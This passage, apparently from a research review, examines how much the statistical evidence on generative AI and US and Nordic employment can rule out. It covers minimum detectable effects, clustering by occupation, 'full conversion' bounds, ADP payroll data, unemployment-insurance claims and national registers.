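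A placebo test can check a base period by running the same comparison on years before the technology existed. For the three years ending between late 2021 and late 2022, Dominski and colleagues found a change in young workers' employment of −0.70 log points, with a standard error of 2.06. This makes it unlikely that the whole 8 percent decline continued an earlier trend. But the test could reliably detect only a decline of about 6 percent or more, so a smaller decline might already have been under way.

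The result also depends on the end date. For workers under 30, the estimate for the three years to the last quarter of 2025 was −3.18 log points, with a standard error of 2.66, which is not statistically significant. One quarter later it was −8.16, with a standard error of 2.70. If the two errors are independent, the change is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so much of it could be chance. Dominski and colleagues also date the arrival of AI agents at work to the first quarter of 2026, and two quarters of data are not enough to tell whether agents or chance explains the change.

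### Why more respondents may not help

Researchers might hope to settle these disagreements with a larger survey, but the number of occupations often limits precision more than the number of respondents does. Everyone in an occupation has the same exposure score, and many things besides AI affect a whole occupation at once. A change in tax law can reduce the demand for bookkeepers, and interviewing more bookkeepers will not show whether AI or the law was responsible. Roughly,

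variance of a group's average = (variance between occupations / number of occupations) + (variance between people / number of respondents).

Suppose that, apart from any AI effect, changes in unemployment have a standard deviation of 1.5 points across occupations, and that the exposed and unexposed groups each contain 50 occupations of equal size. This variation alone gives the gap between the groups a standard error of 0.30 points. If household sampling adds an independent error of 0.10 points, the total standard error is 0.32 points and the minimum detectable effect is 0.89 points. Doubling the number of households lowers the minimum detectable effect only to 0.86 points. It would fall to 0.66 points with twice as many occupations, but the number of occupations in the economy is limited.

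The larger CPS sample that the Senate letter requested would therefore improve the precision of the national unemployment rate more than the precision of this kind of comparison.

Researchers can allow for this problem by clustering their standard errors by occupation, so that workers in the same occupation are not treated as independent evidence. Dominski and colleagues did this. Ahn and Carollo clustered by individual, which allows for repeated interviews with the same person but treats two unemployed bookkeepers as independent.

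To account for this, a standard approximation multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *m* is the average number of observations per occupation and *ρ* is the fraction of the variation in the outcome that is common to an occupation. Ahn and Carollo's job-finding estimate uses 43,778 observations, or about 97 per occupation if spread over 450 occupations. If only 2 percent of the variation were common to an occupation, the standard error would rise from 0.32 to 0.54 points, and their estimate of 1.08 points would go from clearly to barely significant.

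Even clustering standard errors by occupation may understate the uncertainty, because related occupations share shocks. A slump in the technology industry, for example, affects programmers, web developers and database administrators together. Dominski and colleagues report that three-quarters of the variation in exposure growth lies between 22 broad occupational groups, such as office support and health care. When they compared occupations only with others in the same broad group, the estimated decline in young employment was similar, at 9.72 log points. But the standard error rose from 1.92 to 3.27 and the minimum detectable effect rose from 5.4 to 9.2, even though the survey respondents were the same.

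A few occupations can also account for much of the result. Customer service representatives make up about a quarter of the estimated decline among workers under 30, while computer and mathematical occupations make up only 2 percent. Excluding all office-support work reduces the estimate from 8.20 to 6.23 log points, which is still significant.

About two-fifths of the estimate comes from occupational groups whose exposure grew less than average, such as health care and food service, where the number of young workers held steady or grew. If hospitals hired more young nurses because the population was aging, this method would show a larger relative decline in exposed occupations, even if employers had cut no jobs in those occupations.

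## How much displacement the null results rule out

A null finding means that zero lies inside the confidence interval, but every other value in the interval is also compatible with the data, and some of those values may be large. *Two Kinds of Nothing* (Tan, 2026) calls a null "bounded" if the interval excludes every effect big enough to matter and "vacuous" if it does not. Both kinds appear as insignificant in a results table, so a reader has to compare the edges of the interval with a threshold chosen in advance. Many published nulls would not qualify as bounded. *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* (Fitzgerald, 2025) reanalyzed the estimates behind 135 null claims in leading economics journals. For the average claim, 36 to 63 percent of the estimates failed even lenient tests of whether the effect was negligible.

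Meng and Chen derive a threshold for AI from the working time it saves. If AI saves 2 percent of all working hours and employers respond by cutting employment 2 percent, every saved hour has become lost employment. Meng and Chen call this full conversion and test whether the null findings exclude it.

### How much work AI assists and how much time it saves

The time data come from the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 US adults aged 18 to 64. Workers who used generative AI for their job in the previous week report how many days they used it and for how long, choosing from ranges such as 1 to 4 hours a day. The answers imply a lowest and a highest possible total of AI-assisted hours, and the published figure is the midpoint (Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, 2026). For time saved, workers estimate how many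 more hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI (Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, 2026).

Between late 2024 and mid-2026, the share of work hours assisted by AI rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent, and the share of work hours saved rose from 1.4 to 2.2 percent. An hour of AI-assisted work therefore saves a little over 20 minutes. The increase came partly from new users. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of employed adults using generative AI for work in a given week rose from 28.2 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

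With about 164 million people employed, 2.2 percent of work hours is equivalent to about 3.6 million jobs. If employers had eliminated that many jobs at a steady pace between ChatGPT's release and early 2026, the loss would have been about 90,000 a month. That is close to the smallest monthly loss the payroll survey could reliably detect from a year of data, before the tax records arrive.

Full conversion could overstate or understate actual displacement. Employers can use the saved time to produce more, in which case employment need not fall at all. But the survey covers only people who still have jobs, so it misses the hours of anyone AI has already displaced, and it may miss work that software does without a worker's involvement. Respondents also have to guess how long a task would have taken without AI.

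### From saved time to lost jobs

To compare full conversion with the employment data, Meng and Chen assume that employment in each occupation responds to AI according to

change in log employment = −*q* × *D* × *u*.

Here *u* is Massenkoff and McCrory's observed exposure score for the occupation. *D* converts this score into the share of the occupation's work time that involves AI, and *q* is roughly the percentage fall in employment for each percentage point of that share. In the Budget Lab comparison *D* is 0.46, so an occupation with a score of 0.5 is assumed to use AI in 23 percent of its work time. If *q* were 0.36, employment in that occupation would fall by about 8 percent.

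At full conversion, *q* equals the time saved divided by the time assisted. This ratio is 0.36 for the dates of the Budget Lab comparison. It is 0.35 for the dates of the other household-survey comparison that Meng and Chen re-estimated, which follows work by Bharat Chandar of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab.

A null finding sets an upper bound on *q*. The most adverse edge of Chandar's interval is a 4.9 percent relative loss of employment. The exposed group's average score is 0.31 higher than the comparison group's, and *D* is 0.36 for the period, so

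largest *q* compatible with the data ≈ 0.049 / (0.31 × 0.36) ≈ 0.44.

Meng and Chen apply the equation to each occupation separately, then add up the groups, which gives 0.45. A bound below 0.35 would have excluded full conversion.

### What the two employment comparisons exclude

Both comparisons use CPS data. The Budget Lab design sorts 352 occupations into thirds by exposure and follows them from early 2022 to early 2026. Chandar's design compares the top and bottom quarters of occupations by GPT-4 exposure score from late 2022 to early 2025. The table shows how the exposed group's employment changed relative to the comparison group's. Its minimum detectable effects and full-conversion losses are calculated from Meng and Chen's figures.

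| | Budget Lab comparison | Chandar comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated relative change in employment | +1.3% | +0.6% |
| 95 percent interval | −5.0% to +7.6% | −4.9% to +6.3% |
| Minimum detectable effect | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| Relative loss under full conversion | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| Upper bound on *q* | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Value of *q* under full conversion | 0.36 | 0.35 |

In both cases the upper bound is above the full-conversion value, so neither null result rules out that employers turned every hour saved into lost employment. Converting the Budget Lab's published interval gives a similar bound of 0.39, but Meng and Chen consider that conversion only a rough guide because they could not reconstruct the original weights.

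A 95 percent interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the Budget Lab estimate has a standard error of (0.076 + 0.050) / 3.92 ≈ 0.032. Multiplying by 2.8 gives a minimum detectable effect of 0.090, or about 9 percent, which is roughly twice the loss under full conversion. On the same assumptions, the comparison could reliably detect a national loss of about 7 million jobs but not one of 3.6 million.

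This calculation uses only the standard error, because calculating a study's power from its estimated effect is misleading. The World Bank's *Why ex-post power using estimated effect sizes is bad* simulates 10,000 experiments with a true power of 81 percent. Those with insignificant results appeared to have an average power of only 30 percent.

The Budget Lab result is close enough to the threshold that the choice of test matters. A one-sided test of whether losses were as large as full conversion, with a 5 percent chance of wrongly ruling it out, requires an estimate more than 1.645 standard errors from the full-conversion loss. The Budget Lab estimate is 1.84 standard errors away, so this test would reject full conversion. The Chandar estimate is only about 1.5 standard errors away, so the same test would not reject it.

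In placebo tests, the Budget Lab comparison showed a relative gain of 0.8 percent from early 2015 to early 2019. Chandar's showed a relative loss of 3.9 percent from early 2015 to mid-2017, with an interval from −9.2 to +0.9 percent, which is almost exactly the loss full conversion would have caused in the later period. The interval includes zero, so the loss could be due to chance, but an analyst who found the same loss after 2022 could not confidently attribute it to AI.

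### An exclusion that disappeared

In an earlier round of their analysis, Meng and Chen ruled out full conversion in one version of the Budget Lab comparison, which subtracted the 2015 to 2019 trend in relative employment. When they ran more simulations, they could no longer rule it out.

The intervals come from a bootstrap, which repeats the estimate many times, randomly changing the weight on each group of related occupations with each draw. The bottom edge of the interval is the value below which 2.5 percent of the simulated estimates fall. The first run used 499 draws, so only about 12 lay beyond that edge, and a few unusual ones could move it. A later run used 1,996,000 draws and put the upper bound on *q* for the detrended comparison at 0.385, above the full-conversion value of 0.36.

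Simulation error in the bound is about 0.0005 with the larger number of draws. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so with 499 it would have been about 0.03, more than the 0.025 separating the bound from full conversion. Adding draws changed neither the survey data nor the sampling error. Starting the trend in 2016 or 2017 instead gives bounds of 0.39 and 0.37, which also do not exclude full conversion.

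Other choices matter about as much. Meng and Chen acknowledge that they decided how to select, match and weight the occupations after seeing the results. Before they restricted the Budget Lab comparison to a common set of occupations, the estimate was a relative gain of 1.6 percent instead of 1.3. Using later data to determine which occupations qualified would have lowered it to 0.9 or 0.8 percent. These shifts are small relative to the standard error of 3.2 percent, but the largest loss in the interval is only 0.4 points beyond the full-conversion loss. The comparison's low power is therefore a more robust finding than whether the interval includes the full-conversion loss.

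The equation also assumes that employment responds equally to AI time in every occupation. Suppose AI lets companies replace customer service representatives but makes software so cheap that they hire more developers. The average response could be near zero even though many representatives lost their jobs, and no bound on a common *q* would describe either occupation. The model also assumes that displaced workers do not move into the comparison group. If they do, employment there rises and the measured relative loss exceeds the true loss in exposed occupations.

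### Whether exposed workers use AI in proportion to their scores

All these bounds assume that the share of work time involving AI is proportional to an occupation's exposure score. This holds fairly well for computer and mathematical occupations. Their score of 0.33 implies that about 15 percent of their work time involves AI, and workers reported 11.8 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and 15.1 percent in the second.

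The relationship is much weaker across the whole economy. Meng and Chen compared AI hours with exposure across 22 broad occupational groups and found that hours rose 0.23 times as steeply as they would if they were proportional to exposure, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.56. They caution that averages for broad groups do not show how hours vary among detailed occupations.

Other evidence suggests that exposure scores predict actual AI use only loosely. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked workers which of their occupation's ten most important tasks they performed and which they used AI for. Exposure scores explained 5 to 53 percent of the differences in adoption across occupations, depending on the score. Clerical workers use AI less than their scores predict, perhaps because of limited technical skills or data privacy rules, while workers with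 more autonomy often use it more.

Scores based on chat records rely on programs that classify conversations, usually without information on the user's occupation. These programs therefore tend to assign a lawyer's drafting or a scientist's report to a generic task such as editing documents. Bick and colleagues found that over 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations were classified under one editing task, although only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations that list it. They conclude that occupational measures built from chat records, including Massenkoff and McCrory's, are probably inaccurate.

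The nulls are much less informative if AI use rises less steeply with exposure. If AI hours rose only 0.23 times as steeply as assumed, both groups would share most of the time savings, and the comparison would cancel them out. Full conversion would then lower the exposed group's relative employment by about 1.1 percent, well below the minimum detectable effect of 9 percent. The Budget Lab null could exclude full conversion only if hours rose at least 1.10 times as steeply as proportionality implies. That is impossible with a fixed national total, because any multiple above 1 would give negative AI hours to the 379 occupations with an exposure score of zero.

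### What the occupational statistics can add

Meng and Chen ran a similar test with the OEWS. They related employment growth from May 2022 to May 2025 in 686 occupations to observed exposure, comparing occupations within the same broad group and controlling for wages. Where exposure was one standard deviation higher, employment grew 0.69 percent less over the three years, with a standard error of 0.76 percent. The minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × 0.76, or about 2.1 percent per standard deviation.

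Full conversion would have produced a difference of only about 1.2 to 1.4 percent per standard deviation. This is small partly because the May 2025 estimates pool answers going back to November 2022, before most workers used AI. AI assisted an average of about 2.5 to 3 percent of work hours across the six panels, compared with 4.9 percent in May 2025. If the estimated effect stayed the same, the standard error would have to fall by 51 to 64 percent for the interval to exclude full conversion.

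When the comparison is not limited to occupations in the same broad group, more exposed occupations did clearly worse, by 2.7 percent per standard deviation of exposure (interval 1.3 to 4.1). But the same method gave a 1.6 percent shortfall for 2016 to 2019. The difference between the two figures is smaller than its standard error, so most or all of the later shortfall could be a continuation of the earlier pattern.

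Future releases should be more informative even if their standard errors don't shrink, because the same response per hour of AI use will produce a larger change in employment as use grows. Meng and Chen project the smallest response detectable with 80 percent power in each later release, both for successive three-year windows and for growth since a fixed starting year. For the three-year windows they keep the standard error at its May 2025 value, and for the fixed start they interpolate between standard errors estimated over three and six years. They also assume that the mix of occupations and the spread of exposure stay constant and that AI hours are known exactly. They do not present the projection as a forecast of when the data will settle the question.

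By a rough calculation, AI would have to assist about 4.5 percent of work hours, on average across the six panels, for full conversion to produce the threshold difference of 2.1 percent per standard deviation. The panels behind the May 2026 estimates, which are due in spring 2027, probably average about that. The OEWS could therefore have close to an 80 percent chance of detecting full conversion in that release, but only if AI hours are proportional to exposure. If they rise only a quarter as steeply with exposure, the smallest detectable loss is about four times as large.

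### The unemployment gap

Unemployment is a much less sensitive measure of full conversion. In Meng and Chen's re-estimate of the Massenkoff and McCrory comparison, unemployment rose by 0.21 percentage points more among the most exposed quarter of workers than among the unexposed between November 2022 and January 2026 (interval −0.15 to 0.58). Their placebo test on November 2015 to January 2019 gave a larger gap of 0.31 points (interval −0.03 to 0.68). Neither estimate is significant, and a gap of 0.21 points is not unusual enough to attribute to AI.

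The interval also does not exclude much displacement. Meng and Chen assume that a quarter of lost jobs send someone into unemployment and that 45 percent of unemployed people leave it each month. Under those assumptions, full conversion would have raised the average gap by about 0.09 points, less than a fifth of the 0.5 points that the comparison could reliably detect. The top of the interval corresponds to a response more than six times as strong as full conversion. If more of the displaced workers became unemployed, or if they searched for longer, the gap would be wider and the test more useful.

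### A comparison across countries

Comparing countries avoids the need for occupational exposure scores, but it leaves few independent observations. In *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026) examined 24 European countries from 2019 to 2024. They used an index from the OECD's AI policy observatory (OECD.AI) that measures how fast hiring of people with AI skills grows relative to all hiring on LinkedIn. In years when a country's index was one standard deviation higher, its employment growth was 0.47 percentage points lower. The interval for this difference runs from −0.97 to +0.02 percentage points.

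A few countries supply most of the information behind this estimate. By one measure, Estonia accounts for 61 percent of the influence on the result, and the 24 countries together provide about as much information as 2.3 equally informative ones. The minimum detectable effect is usually calculated as 2.8 times the standard error, but that multiple is far too low here because the standard error itself is poorly estimated with so few effective countries. Bertamini and colleagues put the minimum detectable effect at 2.13 points if the effective number of countries is 2.3, and at 0.86 points if it is 5.5, their highest estimate.

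Even if all 24 countries were equally informative, the design could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.70 percentage points of annual employment growth. In an economy with as many workers as the United States, that would be about 1.1 million jobs a year. Bertamini and colleagues point out that this is larger than any employment effect documented for earlier waves of automation, so the design would probably have missed an AI effect as large as any of those. The comparison is loose, because a standard deviation of a hiring index is not equivalent to a given number of industrial robots, but it shows that a null result from this design would rule out little.

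Even with more precise data, the design would have another problem, because the index rises when companies hire either more AI specialists or fewer other workers. A recession that cut general hiring could therefore raise the index and lower employment even if AI had displaced nobody. In a second sample covering 2021 to 2025, the association disappeared once Bertamini and colleagues left out 2021, the year the European labor force survey was redesigned.

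### When a nonsignificant result is informative

Nonsignificant results can still be more informative than significant ones, as Abadie (2020) argues in *Statistical Nonsignificance in Empirical Economics*. Economic effects are rarely exactly zero, and with enough data a test will detect almost any effect that isn't. A significant result from a very large sample therefore confirms only what most readers already believed, while a nonsignificant one is surprising and implies that the true effect is close to zero.

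An earlier version of the article, *On Statistical Non-Significance* (2018), gives an example in which a reader expects an effect of about 1, with a standard deviation of 1. A study with a standard error of 0.32 would have a 70 percent chance of finding a significant effect. The reader would mainly learn from a significant result that the effect is not very close to zero, whereas a nonsignificant result would make most of the larger values they had considered plausible unlikely. The argument changes if readers initially think the effect may well be exactly zero. In a very large sample, a significant result at least doubles the probability they give to a nonzero effect only if they had put the probability of exactly zero above about one-half.

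Few economists would expect AI's effect on employment to be exactly zero, so that part of the argument applies, but the requirement for a large sample isn't met. The CPS has tens of thousands of respondents, but the Budget Lab comparison uses 207 groups of related occupations, and its power against full conversion is only about 30 percent. It would produce a nonsignificant result about 70 percent of the time under full conversion and 95 percent of the time if AI had no effect. Nonsignificance alone therefore favors no effect over full conversion by a factor of less than 1.4. With 80 percent power, the factor would be almost 5.

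Abadie's calculation deliberately considers a reader who learns only whether a result was significant, but the estimate and its standard error contain more information. The Budget Lab estimate was slightly positive, and a value of +1.3 percent is about five times as likely if AI had no effect as it is under full conversion. That is fairly strong evidence, but it assumes that AI hours are proportional to exposure. If they rise only 0.23 times as steeply with exposure, the likelihood ratio falls from about five to 1.2.

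## Payroll-processor records and government administrative data

Dividing a survey's respondents by age and occupation leaves few in each group. Payroll processors and government agencies hold records on millions of workers, so sampling error is small even in narrow groups. But a payroll processor's clients may not resemble other employers, and many of its records lack a job title. Most US government records become available months after the period they cover and don't include occupation.

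### The ADP study

The best-known evidence of an AI labor shock comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms that together employ more than 26 million US workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at client firms that appear in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They matched job titles to occupations and sorted these into fifths by AI exposure, using the GPT-4 ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*.

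From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Compared with where it would be if it had kept pace, employment in the exposed group had a

shortfall = 1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19 percent.

The same measure was 15 percent in July 2025. Earlier versions of the study reported declines of 13 and then 16 percent, but those came from a regression that adjusted for changes at each firm, so the headline figures can't be read as a trend across versions.

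Young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure, so layoffs do not explain the gap. Hiring rates in the two groups diverged after 2022. Base pay barely differed between them.

The losses were largest in occupations where people use Claude mainly to automate tasks. Employment of young workers grew about 10 percentage points less for each standard deviation increase in automation. Occupations where people mostly use Claude as an aid showed no such decline.

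The 19 percent figure overstates the share of jobs young people have lost. The exposed occupations held about 57 percent of the age group's jobs in November 2022, so their decline alone would have cut the group's total employment by about 6 percent. Growth in less exposed jobs offset most of that, so total employment fell by only 1.9 percent. When a graduate takes a restaurant job because no office is hiring, the gap between exposed and less exposed occupations widens, because employment is lower in the first group and higher in the second.

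### Why millions of records still leave a wide margin

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared the most and least exposed fifths in a regression across about 600 occupations. The table shows how much less employment grew in the most exposed fifth, in percentage points, and 2.8 times each standard error. The 2018 sample contains only firms that ADP has served since January 2018, and the 2021 sample is larger.

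| Age group, sample and adjustment | Estimate | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25, 2018 sample, none | −17.9 | 3.6 | 10.1 |
| 22–25, 2018 sample, education | −9.1 | 5.3 | 14.8 |
| 22–25, 2021 sample, none | −19.3 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| 22–25, 2021 sample, education | −5.9 | 7.5 | 21.0 |
| 35–40, 2018 sample, none | +0.1 | 3.1 | 8.7 |

With hundreds of thousands of young workers in the data, sampling error alone would be well under 1 point. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from differences between occupations, so more payroll records would not reduce it.

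Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves the estimate in the 2018 sample and makes it statistically insignificant in the 2021 sample. The adjustment is hard to interpret because more exposed occupations tend to employ more graduates. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has a workforce with more than 35 percent graduates. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, the unadjusted estimate includes that effect as well as AI's. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates, 9 and 18 points, as the ends of a range.

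Earlier trends also complicate the result. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic gain, which was gone by about November 2022. The other 17 took the exposed group below its relative position in 2018 and 2019, so a return to normal cannot explain them.

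The ADP comparison finds no gap among older workers, but the estimates are imprecise. For workers aged 35 to 40, the 95 percent interval runs from about −6 to +6 points, and the standard errors for workers over 40 are similar. If a fifth of the roughly 148 million workers outside the 22-to-25 age group are in the most exposed occupations, a 5 percent loss among that fifth would be about 1.5 million jobs. The comparison could easily miss a loss of that size, because even millions of records do not show what else was happening to those occupations.

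### How well ADP's clients represent the country

The ADP sample overrepresents large firms, manufacturers, wholesalers and workers in exposed occupations. It also leaves out firms that opened or closed during the period, although including them gives similar results. Job titles are missing for about 30 percent of the sample. Where possible, Brynjolfsson and colleagues filled them in from the same worker's records in other months, which made little difference to the results. The raw records are proprietary, so outsiders can check only the occupation-level results.

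The American Community Survey (ACS), a large yearly household survey, suggests that the gap is smaller nationally than in the ADP data. Between 2022 and 2024, young employment grew 13.2 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth in the ADP data, but 2.2 points less in the ACS (confidence interval −5.5 to +1.1). That interval implies a standard error of 1.7 points and a minimum detectable effect of about 4.7 points, so the ACS should have detected a national gap as large as ADP's.

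The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 points in the ADP data and 21.3 in the ACS. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where young employment grew 24.5 points more in the most exposed occupations in the ACS but 7.4 points less in the ADP data. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the ACS may explain part of the difference between the sources. Counting respondents without weights raises the overall ACS gap from 2.2 to 4.7 points, still far below the 13.2 in the ADP data.

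The ACS therefore supports a real decline in white-collar industries but not a national shortfall of 19 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues summarize their revision in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), where they caution that no single study, including theirs, is definitive evidence of AI's effects.

A public dashboard now provides monthly updates of the main results, which makes the ADP data one of the quickest sources on young workers. In June, Fortune (2026) reported from the dashboard that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was shrinking by 3.8 percent a year. It had fallen 2.8 percent in the period to April 2024 and by more than 4 percent a year since. Fortune described the data as covering about one in six American workers. That matches ADP's whole client base, but the sample behind the 19 percent figure covers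 only 2 to 3 percent of US workers.

### What the gap adds to total unemployment

A large loss among young exposed workers barely affects the national unemployment rate, because there are so few of them. Atkinson and Yamco made the conversion in January 2026 using CPS data. Among people aged 20 to 24, the share working in the most exposed third of occupations fell from 16.4 percent in November 2022 to 15.5 percent in September 2025. This age group is about 9 percent of the labor force. If everyone behind the fall had become unemployed,

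rise in the national rate ≈ 0.9 points × 0.09 ≈ 0.08 points,

which Atkinson and Yamco round to 0.1. That is about 140,000 people, a quarter of the smallest monthly rise the CPS could reliably detect.

The CPS decline of 0.9 points is about 5 percent of the group's starting employment. A 19 percent shortfall in the same group would be about 3.1 points, or 0.28 points on the national rate, slightly below the 0.32 points needed for reliable detection in one month. The 0.28-point estimate could be too low because ADP's exposed group is broader, or too high because some of the people missing from exposed jobs are working elsewhere.

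The effect on unemployment is probably even smaller. Atkinson and Yamco found that most of the decline came from fewer young people moving directly from outside the labor force into exposed jobs. Among young people entering the labor force, the share who found such a job in their first month fell by more than 3 percentage points after November 2023. Some of those who did not find one would have found other work, and some would have stayed in education or stopped looking.

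### Hiring and graduates in Census Bureau records

State wage records cover nearly all employers, so they avoid the problem of ADP's unusual clients. The Census Bureau uses them to publish the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which count hires, separations and employment by age and industry. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026) uses these tables to compare industries within each state. In the fifth of industry-state combinations most exposed to AI, regression-adjusted employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. It remained stable in less exposed industries.

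The cause was an immediate and lasting drop in hires, as in the ADP data. But the hiring rate, which divides hires by the size of the workforce, had largely recovered by early 2025 because the workforce had shrunk. Anyone who followed only the rate would have concluded that the problem was over. For example, if an industry with 100 young workers hires 10 a quarter, its rate is 10 percent. If it later has 88 young workers and hires 9, its rate is slightly higher even though it is hiring fewer people.

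Tucker's result supports the direction of the ADP finding, but the sizes are not comparable. Tucker's records do not include occupation, so a bank's programmers and security guards receive the same exposure score. Suppose 70 percent of young workers in exposed industries and 30 percent in other industries have exposed jobs, and AI eliminates 20 percent of those jobs in both groups. Young workers' employment would fall by 14 percent in the first group and 6 percent in the second. The comparison would show a loss of 8 percentage points, less than half the true 20 percent loss in exposed occupations.

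Tucker also compared young workers with older workers in the same industries. Some of the trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic, but replacement hiring of young workers dropped abruptly when ChatGPT appeared.

Another Census Bureau paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), sorted new graduates by college major, which doesn't require knowing what job they would have taken. Initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among graduates with the most exposed majors, and earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because graduates moved to lower-paying sectors. Such moves could help explain why base pay in the ADP data shows no similar decline, because the ADP analysis compares pay within groups of occupations. A graduate who takes a job in a lower-paying occupation doesn't reduce pay in the one they would have entered.

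These losses are compatible with Fairlie and Wu's finding that recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly in summer 2026. If a fifth of graduates had the most exposed majors, a 5-point drop in their employment would lower employment among all graduates by 1 point. The CPS could reliably detect a rise in this group's unemployment only if it were about 2 points or more, and graduates who returned to school would not count as unemployed.

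### Unemployment-insurance claims

Unemployment claims are available sooner than wage records and sometimes include an occupation, but they show layoffs, not reduced hiring. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) used the job title that each claimant selects from a menu. It found no statewide surge in claims from occupations highly exposed to AI between ChatGPT's release and May 2026.

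They first checked whether claims would show an AI-related layoff. They chose six large employers that had publicly attributed mass layoffs to AI and took the planned layoff dates from the legally required notices. Claims from these employers totaled about 100 a week before the layoffs and rose sharply in the week of the layoffs. After allowing for normal turnover, about 58 percent of the affected workers filed within ten weeks.

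That filing rate makes it possible to estimate what the statewide null leaves open. Highly exposed occupations accounted for 27.8 percent of claims in 2017 to 2019 and 30.3 percent in 2023 to 2025, an increase that Hyman and colleagues did not find statistically significant. They now produce about 50,000 initial claims a month, which implies about 165,000 claims in all. The extra 2.5 points would be about 4,100 claims, so

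extra layoffs ≈ 4,100 / 0.58 ≈ 7,000 a month.

California has roughly a ninth of US jobs, so a similar increase nationwide would be about 64,000 layoffs a month. The statewide result is consistent with AI causing that many layoffs or none. The true number could be larger, because workers in a publicized mass layoff are probably more likely to file than those laid off individually.

Claims did rise in some groups. Monthly claims from highly exposed workers with a bachelor's degree increased from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from exposed workers also rose by more than half in the San Francisco Bay Area. Technology firms were cutting staff after a hiring boom during the same period, so Hyman and colleagues do not confidently attribute the increases to AI.

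They found no disproportionate rise among young claimants. This is consistent with the ADP study, because people who have never been hired cannot claim benefits, and many young workers have not worked long enough to qualify.

The state now publishes these figures monthly in California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026). The October data came out on November 12, less than two weeks after the month ended. The three-month average of claims from highly exposed occupations fell 1.3 percent, from about 50,500 to 49,800, which was within the usual fluctuations. Late claims can still change the counts.

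National claims data show that benefit claims by workers in AI-exposed occupations began to rise before ChatGPT's release. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) divided the number of people receiving benefits by employment in each of 22 broad occupational groups. Workers in exposed groups had usually been much less likely to claim than others. The gap began to narrow in early 2022, months before the release, and the exposed workers' risk of claiming then leveled off.

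Frank and colleagues count continuing claims, which rise when people are laid off and also when they take longer to find work. Hyman and colleagues count only new claims, so the two measures need not move together. Broad groups can also hide a loss in one occupation. Frank and colleagues found that claims among computer workers increased after ChatGPT's release in a few states, including California, which is consistent with the Bay Area result.

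Because recent graduates rarely appear in claims data, Frank and colleagues also studied more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier cohorts, and these gaps also began before ChatGPT. This finding challenges the ADP interpretation more directly than the claims data do, because it concerns the same group, young people. However, the LinkedIn data depend on people updating their profiles and leave out graduates with no job listed within three years.

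### Nordic registers

The Nordic countries keep registers that cover nearly every job and link each one to the worker's age and occupation. *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) examines all private-sector employment in Norway up to February 2026. Since October 2022, employment had grown by 0.1 percent in the most exposed occupations and 0.3 percent in the least exposed.

Full coverage eliminates sampling error, but Norwegian occupations still differ for reasons unrelated to AI. If they vary about as much as those in the ADP data, the standard error of the comparison would be about 3 points. The 0.2-point difference would then rule out only relative losses of more than about 6 percent.

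Hernæs and Kostøl describe their estimate for young workers as an "imprecise zero." If the estimate were exactly zero with a standard error of 5 points, the 95 percent interval would exclude relative losses above about 10 percent. That would rule out a Norwegian decline as large as ADP's unadjusted 18 points, but not one of the 9 points that remain after adjusting for education.

A second Norwegian study followed workers aged 22 to 25 from 2015 to March 2025 and also found no displacement, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026). Low use of AI is unlikely to explain this result, because 35 percent of Norwegian workers used generative AI at work in 2025, the highest share in Europe and close to the US figure.

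Results from Finland are similar. Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026), in *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland*, repeated the main ADP analyses with records on the whole population and found no systematic job losses linked to AI exposure. They attribute the modest declines among young workers to demographic change and suggest that Finnish institutions and policies may have protected entry-level jobs.

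Danish researchers have data on who uses AI, so they need not rely on exposure scores. Hyman and colleagues cite Danish administrative records showing that firms that adopted AI did not significantly change their employment. Frank and colleagues summarize a second round of Danish data, in which nearly everyone used chatbots in workplaces that supported chatbot use, but there was still no measurable effect on earnings. These comparisons mostly concern people who already have jobs, so they are weaker evidence about jobs that employers never offered.

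By contrast, researchers using Swedish registers found a significant drop in young people's employment that appeared to be partly due to generative AI, especially in software development and customer service, according to AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people*. A weaker economy mainly caused the overall fall in Swedish job advertisements.

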